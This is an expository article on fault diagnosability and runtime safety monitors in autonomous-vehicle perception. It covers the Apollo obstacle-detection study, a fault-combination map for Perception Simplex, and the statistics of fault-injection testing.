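When two components disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and how the car should respond may depend on which. In *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020) used a theory from the late 1960s about computers whose processors check one another. A system is *t*-diagnosable if the results of the checks always identify every faulty component when no more than *t* are faulty.

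Their small example has five components in a ring. Component 1 checks 2, 2 checks 3, and so on until 5 checks 1. A healthy component's check gives the right result, and a faulty component's check may give any result.

Suppose only component 1 is faulty. Component 5's check of 1 then fails, which means that either 1 or 5 is faulty. If 5 were the only faulty component, component 4's check of 5 would have failed, but it passed. So if there is at most one fault, it must be in 1.

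Now suppose 1 and 2 are both faulty. The only check on 2 comes from 1, so its result is unreliable. If 2's check of 3 passes, the results can be the same as when only 1 is faulty. The ring can therefore identify one fault but not two.

In general, *n* components are *t*-diagnosable if and only if

- *n* is at least 2*t* + 1, so that most components are healthy,
- at least *t* other components check each component, and
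- for every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* components checks more than *p* components outside the group.

Five components would be enough to identify two faults, but each component in the ring has only one checker. If each component also checked the one two places ahead, there would be ten checks instead of five, all three conditions would hold for *t* = 2, and the checks could identify any two faults.

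Perception Simplex has only two obstacle detectors, so *t* is zero by the first condition. When the detectors disagree, comparing their outputs doesn't show which one is wrong, so the design assumes that the geometric detector is right. A third detector, such as one using radar, could make it possible to identify a single fault without that assumption.

The 2022 paper applied the theory to obstacle detection in Apollo. Three detectors use LiDAR, camera and radar, and a fourth component fuses their results. Each of the four outputs can miss or invent an obstacle, put it more than 2.5 m from its true position, or give it the wrong class. The researchers compared every pair of outputs for each of these three kinds of error, 18 checks in all. The number of simultaneous faults the checks can identify depends on how reliable the checks are.

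| Assumption about each check | Faults it is certain to identify |
| --- | --- |
| Fails whenever at least one of the two outputs is wrong | Up to 5 |
| May pass if both outputs are wrong | Up to 3 |
| May pass if either output is wrong | 0 |

The last assumption is the most realistic for at least some of these checks. The check for missed obstacles, for example, only compares how many obstacles each sensor reports in the area they both cover. If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports an obstacle that isn't there elsewhere in that area, the counts match and the check passes, although only the camera is wrong. Antonante and colleagues used this assumption for their deterministic algorithm, so the theory gives no guarantee for that algorithm.

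They therefore also tested several algorithms on ten kinds of difficult scene in a driving simulator. The best one, which weights each check's result by how reliable that check was in training, correctly judged 93.3% of all possible faults as present or absent. That figure overstates its performance, because most possible faults are absent most of the time. The algorithm found 67% of the faults that were present, and 15% of the faults it reported were false alarms.

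The algorithm was also worse than a much simpler method at detecting whether anything was wrong. Raising an alarm whenever any check failed was right in 89% of cases, compared with 77% for the algorithm, which sometimes treated a failed check as a false alarm. The simple method may be better for a monitor that only has to trigger the brakes.

In one further test, two detectors made the same mistake. A deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, so a check failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. For a few metres, however, the deer was outside the radar's view and both the camera and the LiDAR missed it. Their outputs agreed, so every check passed and the alarm stopped. There might have been no warning if the radar had not detected the deer earlier.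 In ten runs under different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision.

### A map for a car with Perception Simplex

The map below covers every single fault and every pair of faults in six components of a car with Perception Simplex. A stationary obstacle, tall enough for certain detection, stands on the planned path. The car is below its safe speed, the sensors work, and data pass between the layers without loss or delay. Each component has one kind of fault:

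- The upstream stage removes the obstacle's LiDAR echoes before the neural detector receives the scan.
- The obstacle detector, a neural network, misses the obstacle.
- The lane detector puts a lane line in the wrong place.
- The planner ignores obstacles.
- The safety-layer detector, which uses geometry, misses the obstacle.
- The brakes do not slow the car.

In each row, the components not named are healthy. For instance, if only the upstream stage is faulty, the neural detector still finds the obstacle, perhaps with a camera.

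The map uses four marks. *Guaranteed* means the published proofs give a failure probability of zero. *Risk reduced* means the monitor makes a crash less likely but guarantees nothing. *Known to fail* means the car hits the obstacle if every component follows the published procedure. *No claim* means the published work does not settle the outcome.

| Faulty components | Mark | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
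| Upstream stage | Guaranteed | The fault can reach the planner only through the obstacle detector, which is healthy |
| Obstacle detector | Guaranteed | The safety-layer detector finds the obstacle and the brakes work |
| Lane detector | No claim | The fault can reach the planner, and the monitor does not check for it |
| Planner | Known to fail | The monitor leaves reported obstacles to the planner |
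| Safety-layer detector | No claim | The proof assumes that this detector never fails |
| Brakes | No claim | The proof assumes working brakes, though the planner may steer around the obstacle |
| Upstream stage, obstacle detector | Guaranteed | The safety-layer detector uses the unfiltered scan |
| Upstream stage, lane detector | No claim | The lane fault can still reach the planner |
| Upstream stage, planner | Known to fail | The obstacle is reported, and the planner ignores it |
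| Upstream stage, safety-layer detector | No claim | The proof assumes a working safety-layer detector |
| Upstream stage, brakes | No claim | The proof assumes working brakes |
| Obstacle detector, lane detector | Risk reduced | The monitor brakes for the missed obstacle, but the lane fault can reach the planner |
| Obstacle detector, planner | Risk reduced | The monitor brakes only while the obstacle remains unreported |
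| Obstacle detector, safety-layer detector | Known to fail | Neither detector finds the obstacle |
| Obstacle detector, brakes | Known to fail | The monitor commands braking, but the car does not slow down |
| Lane detector, planner | Known to fail | The obstacle is reported, and the planner ignores it |
| Lane detector, safety-layer detector | No claim | The lane fault can reach the planner, and the proof excludes the other fault |
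| Lane detector, brakes | No claim | The lane fault can reach the planner, and the proof excludes the other fault |
| Planner, safety-layer detector | Known to fail | The planner ignores the obstacle, and the monitor has no reason to brake |
| Planner, brakes | Known to fail | The planner does not steer away, and the car cannot stop |
| Safety-layer detector, brakes | No claim | The proof excludes both faults, though the planner may steer around the obstacle |

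Three of the 21 entries are guaranteed, two have reduced risk, seven are known to fail and nine have no claim. None of the larger combinations is guaranteed, because each includes a component that the proofs require to be healthy. The guarantee therefore covers three of the 63 faulty combinations.

These counts don't measure how often the faults occur. If missed obstacles are far more common than the other faults, the three guaranteed entries could include most of the faults that occur in practice.

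### The entries that were hardest to decide

The diagram of fault regions by Bansal and colleagues shows only obstacle-detector faults as guaranteed. The two entries that involve the upstream stage follow from the paper's formulas. For a fault in the upstream stage alone, the formulas give a failure probability of zero even without a monitor, so the guarantee does not depend on the monitor. Both entries depend on the shape of the fault graph. If the upstream stage also supplied the planner with the car's position, a fault there could bypass the obstacle detector, and both entries would change to "no claim".

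The combination of obstacle detector and planner faults comes closest to being a fourth guaranteed entry. The theorem in *Perception simplex* states that the car will avoid any stationary obstacle that the driving software fails to detect, with no stated exception for planner faults. But the monitor stops braking once the neural detector finds the obstacle, and it may react too late if the car leaves its planned path. The proof's reasoning still holds if the obstacle stays undetected and the car stays on its path, so splitting the entry by type of planner fault would make part of it guaranteed.

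The two papers also describe Perception Simplex differently. In the 2024 procedure, the monitor looks only for missed obstacles. Bansal and colleagues later present Perception Simplex as a special case of an algorithm that checks every command and brakes if one is unsafe. If the monitor checked each command against every obstacle the geometric detector finds, and approved only commands that left room to brake, the guarantee would cover any combination of faults in the upstream stage, obstacle detector, lane detector and planner. The number of guaranteed entries would rise from 3 to 10, and all the remaining entries would involve the brakes or the safety-layer detector. The map follows the 2024 procedure because it is the one the group specified in detail and tested.

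Even the guaranteed entries depend on software that nobody has fully verified. The detectability proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road. *Perception simplex* acknowledges that the proof does not cover the later steps, which group the points into obstacles and filter out false detections. If one of these steps discarded a real obstacle, the safety-layer detector would be faulty, and that fault together with a missed detection by the neural network would form a pair that is known to fail.

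The map depends on the choice of components. Including the LiDAR as a seventh component would add seven entries, and the guarantee would cover none of them because the group assumes that sensors never fail.

### Testing the combinations that no proof covers

Fault injection can fill in some of the remaining entries. The seven known to fail need only a few runs each to confirm that the real software behaves as the published procedure predicts, so most of the testing should go to the other 11.

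Testers need to control each fault separately. For example, they could delete an obstacle from the neural detector's list and shift the lane lines at the same time. In their 2026 simulations, Bansal and colleagues instead replayed commands recorded on an empty road. Those commands could not react to anything, so the runs in effect combined a missed obstacle with a planner that ignores it. The absence of collisions is some evidence that the monitor handles that pair of faults, but it does not show what happens when the detector recovers partway through.

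Timing can decide whether the car hits the obstacle. In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 17 m/s when the monitor starts braking at 7.5 m/s², 21 m from an obstacle that perception missed. Suppose a faulty planner then holds whatever speed the car has when the monitor releases the brakes.

| How long the detector misses the obstacle after braking starts | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- |
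| 0.5 s | 13.3 m/s |
| 1 s | 9.5 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 5.8 m/s |
| 2 s | 2.0 m/s |
| Until the end of the test | No collision |

Testers who injected the fault for the whole run would find no collisions and might conclude that the monitor handles this pair. Short faults are worse in this case, so a test plan should vary when each fault starts, how long it lasts and which comes first.

Testers need to choose fault sizes just as carefully. For the lane detector, they could shift the lines in steps of 25 cm and then use smaller steps around the point where the result changes. This works well if larger faults always do more harm. When that is uncertain, testers have to cover the whole range, because a moderate error can be more dangerous than a large one. For example, the planner may reject a lane line that is 3 m out of place as implausible but accept one that is 1 m out.

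Of the 11 entries, three are single faults and eight are pairs. With five sizes for each fault, they give 215 settings, or 860 with four different timings. To show with 95% confidence that the collision rate in a setting is below 5%, testers need 59 runs of that setting without a collision, or about 51,000 runs in total. At one minute per run, this would take one computer five weeks. That is feasible, but 5% is a weak standard, and about one in 20 settings with a true collision rate of exactly 5% would still pass. Ten runs without a collision, the number in each of the 2026 simulations, are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%.

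For a monitor that identifies faults, Antonante and colleagues prove a similar limit on what a test can show. With *N* possible faults and *m* independent test samples, the expected number of mistakes per sample is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no more than

average number of mistakes in the test + *N*√(ln(2/*δ*)/(2*m*))

Their Apollo system had 16 possible faults across its components and their outputs, and they tested on 165 samples. The best algorithm made about 1.1 mistakes per sample. At 95% confidence, the second term adds 1.7, which is more than the measured value. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 47,000 samples. The samples would also have to be independent, but the researchers took one every 0.3 seconds, so neighbouring samples often showed nearly the same scene.

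Testers cannot learn how often a combination occurs on the road by doing more runs, because they chose the faults themselves. Suppose a pair of faults leads to a collision in 30% of injected runs. If the pair occurs once in a million hours of driving, it causes one collision in about 3.3 million hours, and if it occurs once in 10,000 hours, it causes one in about 33,000. Because the two faults may not be independent, engineers have to estimate the pair's frequency from moments in driving records when both components were wrong at once.
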